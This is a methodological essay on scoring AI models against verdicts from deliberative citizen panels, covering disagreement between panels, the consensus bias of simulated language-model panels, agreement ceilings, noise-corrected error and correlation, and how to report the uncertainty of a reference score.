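A distribution treats every panel's verdict as a legitimate answer, which some researchers want. Mushkani records the disagreement that remains after deliberation in a "value register", which separates questions that can have an agreed benchmark from contested ones. Mushkani then uses the register to limit what a city may do with a model's output. An evaluator could similarly score a model against one label where panels agree and against the whole distribution where they don't, because a single label on a contested question penalises a model for an answer that many panels would have given.

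Panels can also disagree because something went wrong, such as their facilitators filling a gap in the briefing in different ways. Group members can find it hard to notice when a facilitator is steering them. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money among charities with a language model as facilitator, and the facilitation shifted money towards particular charities even when it left the overall level of agreement unchanged.

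Mushkani's own data partly support the sceptical view. Residents compared pairs of generated street images and chose a neutral answer in 52.4% of 2,100 comparisons. Neutral answers were more common when the images looked alike, the prompt was vague, or the criterion depended on something outside the picture. Some of this indeterminacy came from the materials, and better ones might have removed it.

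Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, distinguish annotators who miss something, annotators who choose the wrong label, and annotators who really disagree. They collected labels for factual errors in chatbots' medical answers, then sent 834 passages to adjudicators. On most of these passages, annotators had disagreed with each other or with a language model. In about 70% of the comparisons, a medical expert found an error where a first-round annotator had found none. Missed errors therefore explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it, because two medical experts agreed on only 81% of the passages that both judged, and two fact-checkers on 67%. If disagreement remains after adjudication on factual questions, an evaluator shouldn't expect a second review to remove it on moral questions.

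With only three panels per question, counts of verdicts aren't enough to determine why panels disagree. The counts of 14, 6, 6 and 14 fit a set of questions that divide panels to different degrees, but they fit equally well if every question has a clear answer and each panel gets it wrong 11% of the time. On a split question, a fourth panel would side with the majority 64% of the time under the first explanation and 80% of the time under the second. Across the 12 split questions, that is about eight panels against ten, which is too small a difference to distinguish the explanations reliably, so the evaluator would need several more panels on each question.

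To distinguish a real dispute from a defective briefing, the evaluator needs data other than verdicts from more panels, because either one would divide each new set of panels.

| Data to collect | Sign of a real dispute | Sign of error |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts under randomly assigned facilitators | Each facilitator's panels differ among themselves | Verdicts follow the facilitator |
| Each panel's written reasons | Panels weigh the same facts differently | Panels assume different facts |
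| Members' certainty about their own answers | Members are sure and differ | Members are unsure |
| Verdicts after the briefing has been corrected | Panels still differ | Panels agree |

Experimental evidence supports measuring certainty. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) measured separately how unsure people were about an item and how much they disagreed. Extra context reduced uncertainty on the most ambiguous tenth of items by 21% when people rated word similarity and by 26% when they rated comment toxicity. On the items with the most disagreement, guidelines written after deliberation reduced disagreement by 22% and 11%, respectively. Adding context to every item made disagreement slightly worse. If members of split panels are unsure, the briefing is the first thing to fix.

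The members' initial answers are useful too. If the panels that decided against alerting the daughter already leaned that way before deliberating, the disagreement is real, but it is between individuals, and chance determined which panels had more members with that view. The distribution of individual opinions then describes the disagreement better than the distribution of verdicts.

### Can simulated panels fill in the distribution?

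Simulating a panel with language models costs a tiny fraction of what a real panel costs. In a November 2026 study, a simulated discussion cost about three yuan per group. If simulated panels varied in the same way as real ones, an evaluator could hold one real panel, simulate a thousand more, and use them to estimate the distribution of verdicts.

The most direct test so far found a large bias toward consensus in simulated groups. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 human discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated group had one agent per human participant, and each agent started from that person's answer before the discussion. The share of human groups that reached full consensus ranged from 24% to 57% depending on the scoring,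 largely because about a fifth of the participants never posted anything, whereas the agents almost always spoke.

Shao therefore compared the 45 groups in which every human had spoken. Of these human groups, 51% reached consensus, compared with 85% of the simulated groups in the model's chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode, gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points. A second comparison, using the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave gaps within half a point of these. Shao chose both comparisons after seeing the results, but the gap in the preregistered comparison of all 100 groups was even larger.

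The simulated groups also resembled each other too much, which is different from agreement within each group. In the reasoning mode, 84% of them agreed on the correct cards, compared with 11% of the human groups under the strictest scoring. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, the reasoning groups still nearly always agreed, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer. Running more simulations wouldn't have exposed either bias, because the error doesn't average out.

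Other studies suggest how this happens. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* that simulated groups follow majorities more often than human groups, share less of the information that only one member has, and converge earlier. Simulated members may also start out too similar. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), the average distance between two participants' positions before deliberation was 18.8 for humans and about 6.5 for models.

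Jang and colleagues report the most worrying result for between-panel variance. They started rooms of six agents with all members on one side of a policy question, all on the other, or evenly split. On six of seven questions, the rooms ended close together regardless of where they started. In five of the six models, the final balance of opinion was also nearly the same whether or not the agents could see each other's contributions. The choice of members and the discussion, two of the main reasons real panels differ, therefore have little effect on the verdict in such a simulation.

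The bias isn't always towards agreement. When Shao replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of AI-assisted hiring, the agents held on to their opinions more firmly than the students had. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026), agents played the jurors of the film *12 Angry Men*, and 17 of 18 simulated juries failed to reach a verdict. Both studies are small, and Ersoz used two older models, but they rule out a simple fix such as widening every simulated distribution by a constant factor. Shao's ethical discussions most resemble the bills question.

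*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated groups for a narrower but more useful purpose, predicting how a change to a scenario affects group decisions. It recreated foreign-policy experiments in which 771 human groups had discussed a decision, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. Each experiment changed one feature of the scenario, such as whether it described a policy's results as lives saved or lives lost. In five of six comparisons, the change moved the simulated groups in the same direction as the human groups. In four of the six, the results also matched on whether the effect was statistically significant.

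The simulations did worse on how much members disagreed afterwards. The table gives the average variance within advisory groups with a leader, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Human groups | Simulated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between a safe and a risky policy | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| Judging whether an incident was hostile | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Evaluating a proposal from a rival country | 0.042 | 0.012 |

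The simulated advisers disagreed too much on the first task and far too little on the other two. These results leave out many groups because not every agent gave a usable answer. They also describe the spread within groups, whereas a verdict distribution needs the spread between groups.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether simulated answers could improve an estimate from a small human sample. In the experiments with individuals that used a quarter of the human data, the average error was 0.085 with simulated answers and 0.086 without. When the human sample over-represented certain kinds of people, adding simulated answers increased the error on average.

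An evaluator can reasonably use simulated panels to try out a briefing, or to guess which of two versions would shift verdicts upwards, before paying for real panels. But simulated panels shouldn't count towards *K*. Adding 100 simulated verdicts to the three real ones on the bills question would produce a narrow interval that mostly reflects the simulator, and a model from the simulator's family would probably score well against it.

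## Scoring models against labels that are themselves uncertain

Suppose 90% of all possible panels would decide that the assistant should alert the daughter. A model that always answers yes will agree with a new panel 90% of the time, and no model can do better without information about which panel will supply the label. The best achievable score is therefore below 100%, and an evaluator has to know what it is before judging whether a model's score is good or bad.

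### The highest possible agreement

If a share *p* of panels would say yes, the best fixed answer matches a new panel's verdict with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Two panels agree when both say yes or both say no, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

| Share of panels that say yes | Two panels agree | Majority of three panels agrees with a new panel | Best fixed answer agrees with a new panel | Best fixed answer agrees with the majority of three |
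|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 61% | 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 82% | 88% | 90% | 97% |

In the bottom row, a model can agree with a panel 90% of the time, while two panels agree with each other only 82% of the time. The model scores higher because it gives the more common verdict every time, while one panel in ten gives the other verdict, so the higher score isn't evidence of better judgment. The majority verdict of several panels is a fairer comparison because it also filters out unusual verdicts. With only three panels, it reaches 88%.

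Machine learning researchers nonetheless often claim that agreement between annotators limits a model's score. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this claim by simulation. Two simulated annotators labelled the same 100 test items, choosing each label with a probability that depended on one feature of the item. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their other labels scored 0.67 against the annotators on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The annotators scored 0.58 against each other. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that scored higher than the agreement between their annotators.

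The last two columns of the table differ only in the label. Switching a benchmark from one panel's verdict per question to the majority verdict of three panels could raise a model's score from 90% to 97% without any change in the model, so an agreement rate means little unless the evaluator reports which kind of label was used.

For a set of questions, the ceiling is the average of max(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is hard to estimate from a few panels. In the example of 40 mostly clear questions, three panels gave 0, 1, 2 and 3 yes verdicts on 14, 6, 6 and 14 questions respectively. The obvious estimate is the share of verdicts on the winning side of each question, which is 90%. This is too high if questions really divide panels to different degrees, because it treats three unanimous panels as proof that every panel would agree. The beta-binomial model fitted to the same counts gives a ceiling of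 86%. If every question instead has a clear answer and each panel gets it wrong 11% of the time, the ceiling is 89%. A model that scores 86% could therefore be at the ceiling or three points below it.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) found a much larger spread with emotion labels for texts that had 3.4 annotators each on average. With seven categories, the lowest possible error rate ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the estimator. The unavoidable share of one classifier's errors ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. Inoshita recommends using some annotators to estimate the ceiling and others to score the model, and treating a score above the ceiling as a warning of a problem with the estimate or the data. The same split works for panels, although with three panels per question one side would have only one verdict.

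Agreement is also the wrong score for a model that is supposed to stand in for a panel. If 90% of panels say yes, a model that says yes in 90% of its runs matches the verdict distribution exactly but would agree with a new panel only 82% of the time. A model that always says yes would agree 90% of the time. To reward a match with the distribution, an evaluator has to score the model's probability for each verdict.

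### Squared error and the noise in a frequency

Let *q* be the model's probability of a yes and *f* the share of *K* panels that said yes. The expected squared difference between them is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*

The first term is the error the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the variance of the frequency, which adds the same amount to every model's expected squared error, whatever the model answers. With *p* = 0.7 and three panels, a perfect model gets an expected squared error of 0.21/3 = 0.07, about the same as a model that is wrong by 26 percentage points would get against a perfect label.

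The evaluator doesn't know *p*, but can estimate the second term from the panels. On average, *f*(1 − *f*) is smaller than *p*(1 − *p*) by a factor of (*K* − 1)/*K*, so subtracting *f*(1 − *f*)/(*K* − 1) removes the bias exactly. For a perfect model that answers 0.7, the four possible results are:

| Yes verdicts from three panels | Probability | Squared error | Amount to subtract | Corrected error |
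|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 0.490 | 0 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.134 | 0.111 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.001 | 0.111 | −0.110 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

The squared errors average 0.07 and the corrected errors average zero when both are weighted by their probabilities. The corrected error for a single question can be far from the true value and is often negative, so it is useful only when averaged over many questions. Replacing the negative values with zero would bring the bias back.

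*Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2020) derives this correction for medical images that several experts had labelled, and tests it on a simulated perfect predictor with two or five labels per item. The uncorrected error was well above zero, and the correction removed most of the excess even with two labels. The correction requires at least two labels per item because the formula divides by *K* − 1, so an evaluator with one panel per question cannot separate the model's error from the panel's.

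Such an evaluator can still rank models. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, derive the same correction for a different problem, where the noisy frequency is the share of a model's repeated answers that are correct. They point out that the subtracted amount depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every method and does not change the ranking.

Uncertainty in the labels makes the relative difference between two models look smaller. If their true errors are 0.01 and 0.02, one is twice the other, but adding 0.07 to each gives scores of 0.08 and 0.09. The ranking can also be wrong if the models are scored against different labels. A perfect model scored against three panels per question gets 0.07, while a model with a true error of 0.03, scored against ten panels, gets 0.03 + 0.021 = 0.051 and appears better.

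The correction assumes independent panels. If they share a presenter, their verdicts may vary too little, and the evaluator will then subtract too little.

For numerical verdicts, the amount to subtract is *s*²/*K*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the verdicts. On the bills question, the verdicts of 6.5, 5.4 and 7.0 have a variance of 0.67, which gives a correction of 0.22. The model that answered 7.0 has a squared error of 0.49 against the average of 6.3, or 0.27 after correction. The model that answered 5.5 has a squared error of 0.64, or 0.42 after correction. Because the example is invented, we know that the average over all possible panels is 5.9, so the true squared errors are 1.21 and 0.16, and the second model is much better. The correction removes a bias that would persist over any number of questions, but it doesn't remove the chance error in a single label, which here is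 0.4 too high.

Evaluators often prefer absolute error because it is in scale points, but it has no equally simple correction. Noise adds the same amount to every model's squared error, but it adds more to the absolute error of a good model than to that of a bad one. Suppose one model always gives the average verdict and another is always one point away from it. Against single panels with a standard deviation of 0.75, their expected absolute errors are 0.60 and 1.06, a difference of 0.46, which is less than half the real difference of one point. Evaluators who report absolute error should therefore also report the corrected squared error, perhaps with its square root to return to scale points.

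A model's own answers also vary, but this noise is easy to reduce by running the model more times on each question. Yang and colleagues settled on 100 runs per question, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for a probability near 50% but biases the squared error by at most 0.0025.

### Correlations with noisy labels

Some evaluators ask whether a model ranks questions as panels do, and report a correlation across questions. Noise in the labels pulls this correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation:

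observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of labels × reliability of model's answers)

The true correlation is the one that noise-free labels and model answers would give. If the model's score averages many runs, its reliability is close to 1, and the highest correlation it can reach with the labels is about the square root of the panel reliability. With a panel reliability of 0.60, a perfect model would have a correlation of 0.77 with single-panel labels, and a model whose true correlation is 0.80 would have an observed correlation of 0.62. Against averages of three panels, which have a reliability of 0.82, the second model's observed correlation would be 0.72.

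Two panels would correlate 0.60 with each other, so that model again appears to beat the panels. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case. Bafna and colleagues predicted answers to 22 questions that were new to a Baltimore survey, including how conservatives and liberals would differ on each. One fine-tuned model's predictions correlated 0.47 with the differences in a random half of the respondents, although the two halves correlated only 0.35 with each other. They explain that this is possible because a prediction has no sampling noise of its own. The ceiling for a half-sample is √0.35 = 0.59, so the model was still below it.

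A ceiling can also show that noise explains little of a model's shortfall. For the average answers to the same questions, the two halves correlated 0.98 and the model without fine-tuning reached 0.71, so nearly all of that shortfall is the model's own error. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which predicts how safe people find street images, single ratings had a reliability of 0.138. With several ratings per image, the ceiling was 0.74, but the model reached only about 35% of that ceiling.

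Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates the true correlation. The result depends heavily on the reliability, which is itself an estimate. Suppose a pilot gives a panel reliability of 0.60 with an interval from 0.40 to 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.62 then corresponds to a true correlation between 0.72 and 0.98, before allowing for the limited number of questions. Corrected values can exceed 1. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) caps them at 1 and warns that underestimating the reliability leads to overcorrection. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) follows the safer practice of reporting the observed correlations and the reliabilities alongside the corrected values.

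Label noise also makes the labels more spread out than a perfect model's predictions. In a nested design with the invented variances, labels from single panels have a variance across questions of 2.0 + 0.56 = 2.56, or a standard deviation of 1.60. A perfect model would reproduce the average verdicts, which have a standard deviation of 1.41. An evaluator who compared the two standard deviations would wrongly conclude that the model underestimates the differences between questions by 12%.

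*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) corrects for this when comparing models with surveys from many societies. It splits the respondents in half and uses the covariance between the halves, which contains only the variation they share. An evaluation with two panels per question can use the covariance between their verdicts in the same way.

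### DeliberationBench

DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues' benchmark, covers 65 policy proposals in 12 topics. Its labels are the opinion shifts in four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 393 to 962 participants each. Three of the polls covered political reform, climate and energy, and taxes and benefits, and the fourth, the Meta Community Forum, covered how AI chatbots should behave.

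Hewitt and colleagues measured how models shift opinions on the same proposals. They randomly assigned each of 4,088 Americans to a topic and to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10, talked to the model for about ten minutes, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the assigned topic, and a control group discussed travel.

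The average shifts after these conversations were positively associated with the shifts in the polls, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so the content of the conversations seems to matter. But the conversations did not reproduce all the effects of deliberation. The standard deviation of participants' opinions rose by about 0.1 points after the conversations, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change noticeably after the conversations.

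The six models had similar effects, with no significant difference on any topic after correction for multiple tests. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two models' average shifts on a proposal has a standard error of 0.32, so the study would often miss a difference of half a point.

Hewitt and colleagues note that noise in both the polls and the experiment attenuates their correlations, which therefore "likely understate the degree of association". Correcting for this noise requires a reliability for each of the two measures. If the observed correlation were 0.40, and the reliabilities were 0.8 for the poll shifts and 0.6 for the conversation shifts, the corrected correlation would be 0.40/√(0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.58.

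An evaluator could estimate the reliability of 0.8 by splitting a poll's participants into random halves. But both halves read the same briefing and heard the same experts, so the split measures only the noise from sampling participants. With one poll per proposal, the evaluator can't tell how much the result would have differed in a second poll with a new briefing. If the reliability across whole polls were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the corrected correlation would be 0.73.

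Noise in the labels could also raise the correlation. Attenuation is expected when this noise is unrelated to the models, but the models may have learned from the same published arguments that went into the briefings, or from reports of the polls themselves. A one-sided briefing could then shift poll participants in the same direction as the models shift their users.

The 65 proposals also amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests, because about half come from the Meta forum, and repeating that one event would change all of its shifts together. There is fairly good evidence that models move people in the same direction as these four polls did, but it is unknown whether they would match a new set of polls equally well.

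### Comparing two models on the same panels

Label noise does less harm when two models are scored against the same panels' verdicts. Suppose three panels each judge 100 short questions with three possible answers, spending fifteen minutes on each question. Each panel then needs 25 hours of discussion, about as much as a four-day planning cell allows. The table shows how often two models agree with each panel.

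| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.743 | ± 0.087 |
| Model B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.707 | ± 0.072 |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.037 | ± 0.038 |

The intervals are *t* intervals with two degrees of freedom. Those for A and B overlap almost completely, but the data may still show which model is better, because both models were scored against the same panels. Both score well against panel 1 and worse against panel 2, probably because panel 2 gave more unusual verdicts. Subtracting one model's score from the other's within each panel removes this shared variation. This halves the interval for the difference, which would be ± 0.073 if the two sets of scores were treated as independent.

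The interval for the difference still just includes zero, with a p-value of 0.053. It is wide mostly because there are only three panels. A fourth panel that left the average and standard deviation of the differences unchanged would narrow the interval to ±0.024.

Pairing doesn't always narrow the interval. If model B had scored 0.69, 0.74 and 0.69, its average would be the same, but the differences would be 0.09, −0.03 and 0.05, and the interval would be ± 0.15. This happens when panels lean in different directions and those leanings favour different models. The wide interval is then correct, because another panel could easily reverse the ranking.

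An evaluator who only wants to compare A and B can also save panel time. Suppose the models give the same answer to 79 of the 100 questions. Those questions contribute nothing to the difference, whatever the panels decide. Judging only the other 21 would take each panel about five hours instead of 25, so the same total discussion time would be enough for 14 panels. The evaluator would then have no estimate of either model's overall agreement with the panels, and might need new panels to include a third model.

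### When the questions are a sample too

The interval of ± 0.038 reflects how much the result would vary if new panels judged the same 100 questions. Claiming that A is closer to panels on questions of this kind in general requires a wider interval, because B might have been closer on another 100 questions.

The calculation starts with the difference between the models on each question with each panel. It is 1 if only A agrees with the panel, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the 100 questions gives the three panel differences in the table, and averaging over the three panels gives 100 question differences. With *n* questions and *K* panels, the squared standard error is

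(variance of panel differences)/*K* + (variance of question differences)/*n* − (residual variance)/(*nK*)

The residual variance is the variance left after removing the panel and question averages, as in the two-way analysis of panel reliability. The first two terms each include it, so the formula subtracts it once to avoid double counting.

Suppose that, of the 21 questions on which the models differ, all three panels side with A on eight and with B on six. On the other seven, at least one panel chooses an answer that neither model gave. The question differences then have a variance of 0.161, the panel differences 0.00023 and the residual 0.023:

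0.00023/3 + 0.161/100 − 0.023/300 = 0.0016

The first and third terms happen to cancel. The standard error is 0.040, and the 95% interval for the difference is 0.037 ± 0.080, about twice as wide as before. More panels would barely narrow it, because nearly all of the uncertainty now comes from the questions. Narrowing the interval enough to exclude zero would take about 470 questions.

### Resampling panels and questions together

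For scores without a convenient formula, such as a corrected correlation, evaluators usually turn to the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new data sets from the existing one. In a crossed design, it has to resample both panels and questions:

1. Draw *K* panels at random from the *K* available, allowing repeats.
2. Draw *n* questions in the same way.
3. Calculate both models' scores from the drawn panels' verdicts on the drawn questions, and take the difference.
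4. Repeat several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Both models must be scored against the same draw, or the benefit of pairing is lost. Each panel's verdicts must also stay together, for the same reason that each rater's labels must.

This procedure fails with three panels, because they allow only ten distinct resamples, and one draw in nine consists of the same panel three times. If the evaluator keeps the questions fixed and resamples only the panels, the differences of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.05 give a bootstrap interval from 0.02 to 0.05, which is the range of the data. This interval excludes zero, so the evaluator would report that A is better, although the *t* interval includes zero. For a symmetric distribution, the range of three results contains the true average only 75% of the time, because all three fall on the same side of it one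 time in four. Running more repetitions doesn't help, since the ten possible resamples stay the same.

With few panels, it is better to handle the two sources of variance separately. The evaluator can bootstrap the questions, of which there are many, and use a *t* interval or a prior for the panels. If that is impractical, the remaining option is to resample only the questions and restrict the claim to the panels that were held. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) resampled the 1,000 items but not the judges, which were nine language models deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors were so correlated that the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, with an interval from 2.07 to 2.31. Kohli specifies that the interval applies to "these specific judges". An interval for nine judges of this kind in general could be much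 wider.

Nested designs avoid most of this difficulty. A bootstrap that draws questions along with all their panels includes the variation between questions and between panels, and 100 questions with one panel each provide 100 independent units. To hold the questions fixed, the evaluator would have to resample panels within each question. With three panels per question, this understates the panels' contribution to the variance by a third, so the evaluator should multiply the estimated contribution by 3/2. With one panel per question, resampling within questions produces no variation, so the evaluator can only make claims about the wider pool of questions.

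## Reporting the uncertainty of a reference score

Most people who use a reference score will never have seen the panels behind it, so they depend on what the evaluator publishes. Suppose an evaluation has 20 questions, each with four panels of its own. One question is whether an assistant should tell a patient's doctor about missed doses of medicine against the patient's wishes. A complete report on it could read:

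> The reference score is 6.9 on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 10 (certainly). It is the average verdict of four panels, which returned 6.5, 7.8, 5.9 and 7.4. Each verdict is the average of 12 members' private answers after discussion. From these four panels alone (standard deviation 0.86, 3 degrees of freedom, multiplier 3.18), the 95% interval for the average verdict of all panels run this way is 5.5–8.3, and the 95% range for a fifth panel's verdict is 3.8–10.0. With a standard deviation of 0.9, pooled over all 20 questions (60 degrees of freedom, multiplier 2.00), the interval is 6.0–7.8 and the range is 4.9–8.9. The organisers assigned members to panels at random from one pool. Each panel had a different facilitator, but all four used the same briefing, so the intervals do not cover the effect of a different briefing.

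### Which figure to use

The right figure depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Reader's question | Four panels alone | With the pooled value |
|---|---|---|
| What do panels like these answer on average? | 5.5–8.3 | 6.0–7.8 |
| What might the next panel answer? | 3.8–10.0 | 4.9–8.9 |
| How likely is the next panel to average below 5? | 7% | 3% |
| How much do panels differ (standard deviation)? | 0.5–3.2 | 0.8–1.1 |
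| How much label noise is in a model's squared error? | 0.19 | 0.20 |

A developer who wants a model to give the typical considered answer needs the first row. A hospital about to hold its own panel needs the second, because its verdict could easily fall outside 6.0–7.8. The same distinction applies to certified materials in chemistry. *Evaluating, Expressing, and Propagating Measurement Uncertainty for NIST Reference Materials* (Possolo, 2020) gives the example of a blood serum with a certified vitamin D concentration of 39.4 ± 0.8 ng/mL. Possolo warns that this interval describes what is known about the true value, not the range that should contain 95% of users' own measurements.

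Pooling narrows the first interval, even though the pooled standard deviation is slightly larger than the question's own, because the multiplier falls from 3.18 to 2.00. The multiplier is smaller because 80 panels give a far better estimate of how much panels differ than four do. JCGM (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, recommends a pooled value for a "well-characterized measurement under statistical control". Here, that means panels differ by about the same amount on every question. The four verdicts are a weak check on that assumption. If the standard deviation between panels on this question were actually 1.5, four verdicts would still be this similar about one time in five, and the correct interval would be about 5.4–8.4. The 60 degrees of freedom also depend on each question having its own panels.

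As with a prior, an evaluator should decide whether to pool before seeing the verdicts, and then publish both intervals.

The report gives its multipliers because readers tend to assume a value of about 2. With four panels and no pooling, an interval of two standard errors on either side of the score has only 86% coverage. NIST, the US standards institute, uses 2 by default and requires an explanation for any other choice. One of its example statements gives a multiplier of 2.26, based on nine degrees of freedom.

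A bare "6.9 ± 0.9" would be ambiguous. The 0.9 could be the pooled standard deviation or the half-width of the pooled interval, since both are 0.9 here, and some readers would mistake it for the standard error, which is 0.45. JCGM advises against using ± for standard errors. Possolo describes a published protein measurement of 65.8 g/L with an undefined uncertainty of 1.6. The researchers had listed their five results, so he could work out that 1.6 was probably the standard deviation, and so not directly comparable with the 95% uncertainty on the material's certificate.

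### A score from one panel

Many evaluators can convene only one panel per question. The panel of ten on the bills question averaged 6.5, with a standard error of 0.40 calculated from the spread of its members' answers. This figure is only a lower bound on the score's standard error, as Clauser and colleagues concluded for exam panels.

Possolo describes a close parallel, which metrologists call dark uncertainty. Two methods of measuring the concentration of a metal solution can each give very consistent results and still disagree with each other. In more than half of NIST's solutions of this type, the disagreement between methods is at least twice as large as the uncertainty from either method alone. A laboratory cannot detect this disagreement by repeating one method with the same instrument. Similarly, questioning the same ten panel members more closely would not show how much a second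 panel's verdict might differ from theirs.

The evaluator therefore has to assume a between-panel standard deviation and show how much the result depends on it.

| Assumed standard deviation | Member correlation this implies | 95% range for the average verdict | 95% range for the next panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 6.5 ± 1.0 (5.5–7.5) | 5.1–7.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 6.5 ± 1.8 (4.7–8.3) | 4.0–9.0 |
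| 1.5 | 0.56 | 6.5 ± 2.9 (3.6–9.4) | 2.3–10 |

The second column, calculated using the members' variance of 1.61, helps readers judge whether each assumption is believable. A standard deviation of 0.5 is barely above the minimum of 0.40 and implies a correlation of 0.05, which is within the range found in structured public deliberation. A standard deviation of 1.5 implies that more than half of the variance in individual answers lies between panels. That would be surprising for private answers after a facilitated discussion, but less so for unanimous verdicts.

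It also helps to report the standard deviation between panels at which the conclusion would change. One panel supports the claim that panels lean towards alerting the daughter (an average above 5) only if that standard deviation is below 1.5/1.96 = 0.77. The planning value for this kind of verdict was 0.8, so one panel is not enough.

JCGM accepts assumed values of this kind as Type B evaluations, which rest on judgement and earlier data, whereas Type A evaluations use statistics on repeated observations. It adds that a Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation based on few observations. A standard deviation estimated from four panels has a relative uncertainty of about 41% by JCGM's approximate formula, so a value borrowed from 20 similar questions could well be more accurate.

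The ranges in the table are based on the assumed value being exactly right. An evaluator who thinks that 0.9 could easily be a quarter too high or too low can use the same formula in reverse to convert this 25% relative uncertainty into eight degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier to 2.31 and widens the range to ± 2.1.

The wording should make the assumption hard to miss:

> One panel of ten scored this question 6.5. The organisers held no second panel, so these data cannot show how much panels differ. If the standard deviation between panels is 0.9, as on 20 similar questions, the average verdict of such panels probably lies between 4.7 and 8.3. With a standard deviation of 0.5 the range is 5.5–7.5, and with 1.5 it is 3.6–9.4.

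This wording avoids the term "confidence interval", which JCGM reserves for cases where every component comes from repeated observations.

An evaluator with no basis for an assumption can still publish the score if the label makes its status clear. Until July 2020, NIST used two names for its non-certified values, according to its *SRM Definitions*. "Reference values" were reported with an uncertainty that might be incomplete, and "information values" were reported without one. A 6.5 from one panel, reported without an uncertainty, is an information value in this sense. Even the four-panel score would not qualify as certified, because NIST requires that all known or suspected sources of bias have been investigated or accounted for, and all four panels read the same briefing.

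### What medical researchers report about their panels

When no single test can establish a diagnosis, several medical experts review each patient's records and agree on a diagnosis, and researchers then score a new test against it. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 such studies and found that 83% left out key information about the panel. Only 36% reported how the panel handled disagreements, and seven tested whether the group decision was reproducible.

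Bertens and colleagues suggest testing this by having the panel reassess some of its patients without seeing its first judgments. That measures how consistent one panel is with itself, but it would miss most of the variance between panels, because the same people would bring the same convictions and habits to both sessions. An evaluator who repeats a question with the same panel should report the result as repeatability and not use it as a substitute for a second panel.

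Their review also covers the risk that seeing the result of the test under study will influence the experts' diagnosis and make the test look more accurate than it is. Of the 32 studies that withheld some results from the panel, 23 withheld those of the test under study. Evaluators of language models could easily introduce the same bias by opening a panel's discussion with a model's answer or having the model draft the briefing. If members must see the model's answer, they should record their own first.

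*The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) sets out 20 reporting standards for expert assessments of this kind. Researchers should report how many panels assessed each case, whether experts first judged alone, and how they resolved disagreements. They should also report the reliability between raters or panels, or explain why they could not calculate it. The option to explain suits single-panel labels well, since "we held one panel, so we could not estimate this" is much more informative than not mentioning reliability. In a check of 30 articles from 2022 and 2023, most did not report reliability.

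The guideline sets no minimum number of experts, and a reliability coefficient does not give the error of a label in scale points. Metrologists require reports to state that error, with its components and their degrees of freedom, but their rules do not specifically cover discussion. A report on deliberated labels needs both the procedural detail of the medical guidelines and the numbers that metrologists require.

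*ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* is a broader guideline for consensus methods in biomedicine. According to the part of its checklist reprinted in *Improving the Transparency and Replicability of Consensus Methods*, researchers should link to the study's registration or state that they did not register it. For panels, the registered plan should include any pooling of variances, any assumed standard deviation and how panels that fail to agree will be treated.

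### What to publish

JCGM suggests that researchers ask whether others could update the result "if new information or data become available". Anyone who has the four verdicts from the medication question can do this, but someone who has only the score of 6.9 cannot. For example, if another team later runs a fifth panel in the same way and it returns 5.2, the average becomes 6.6 and the interval from the panels alone becomes 5.2–7.9.

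| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Every panel's verdict on every question | To recalculate the average and the spread, and to add later panels |
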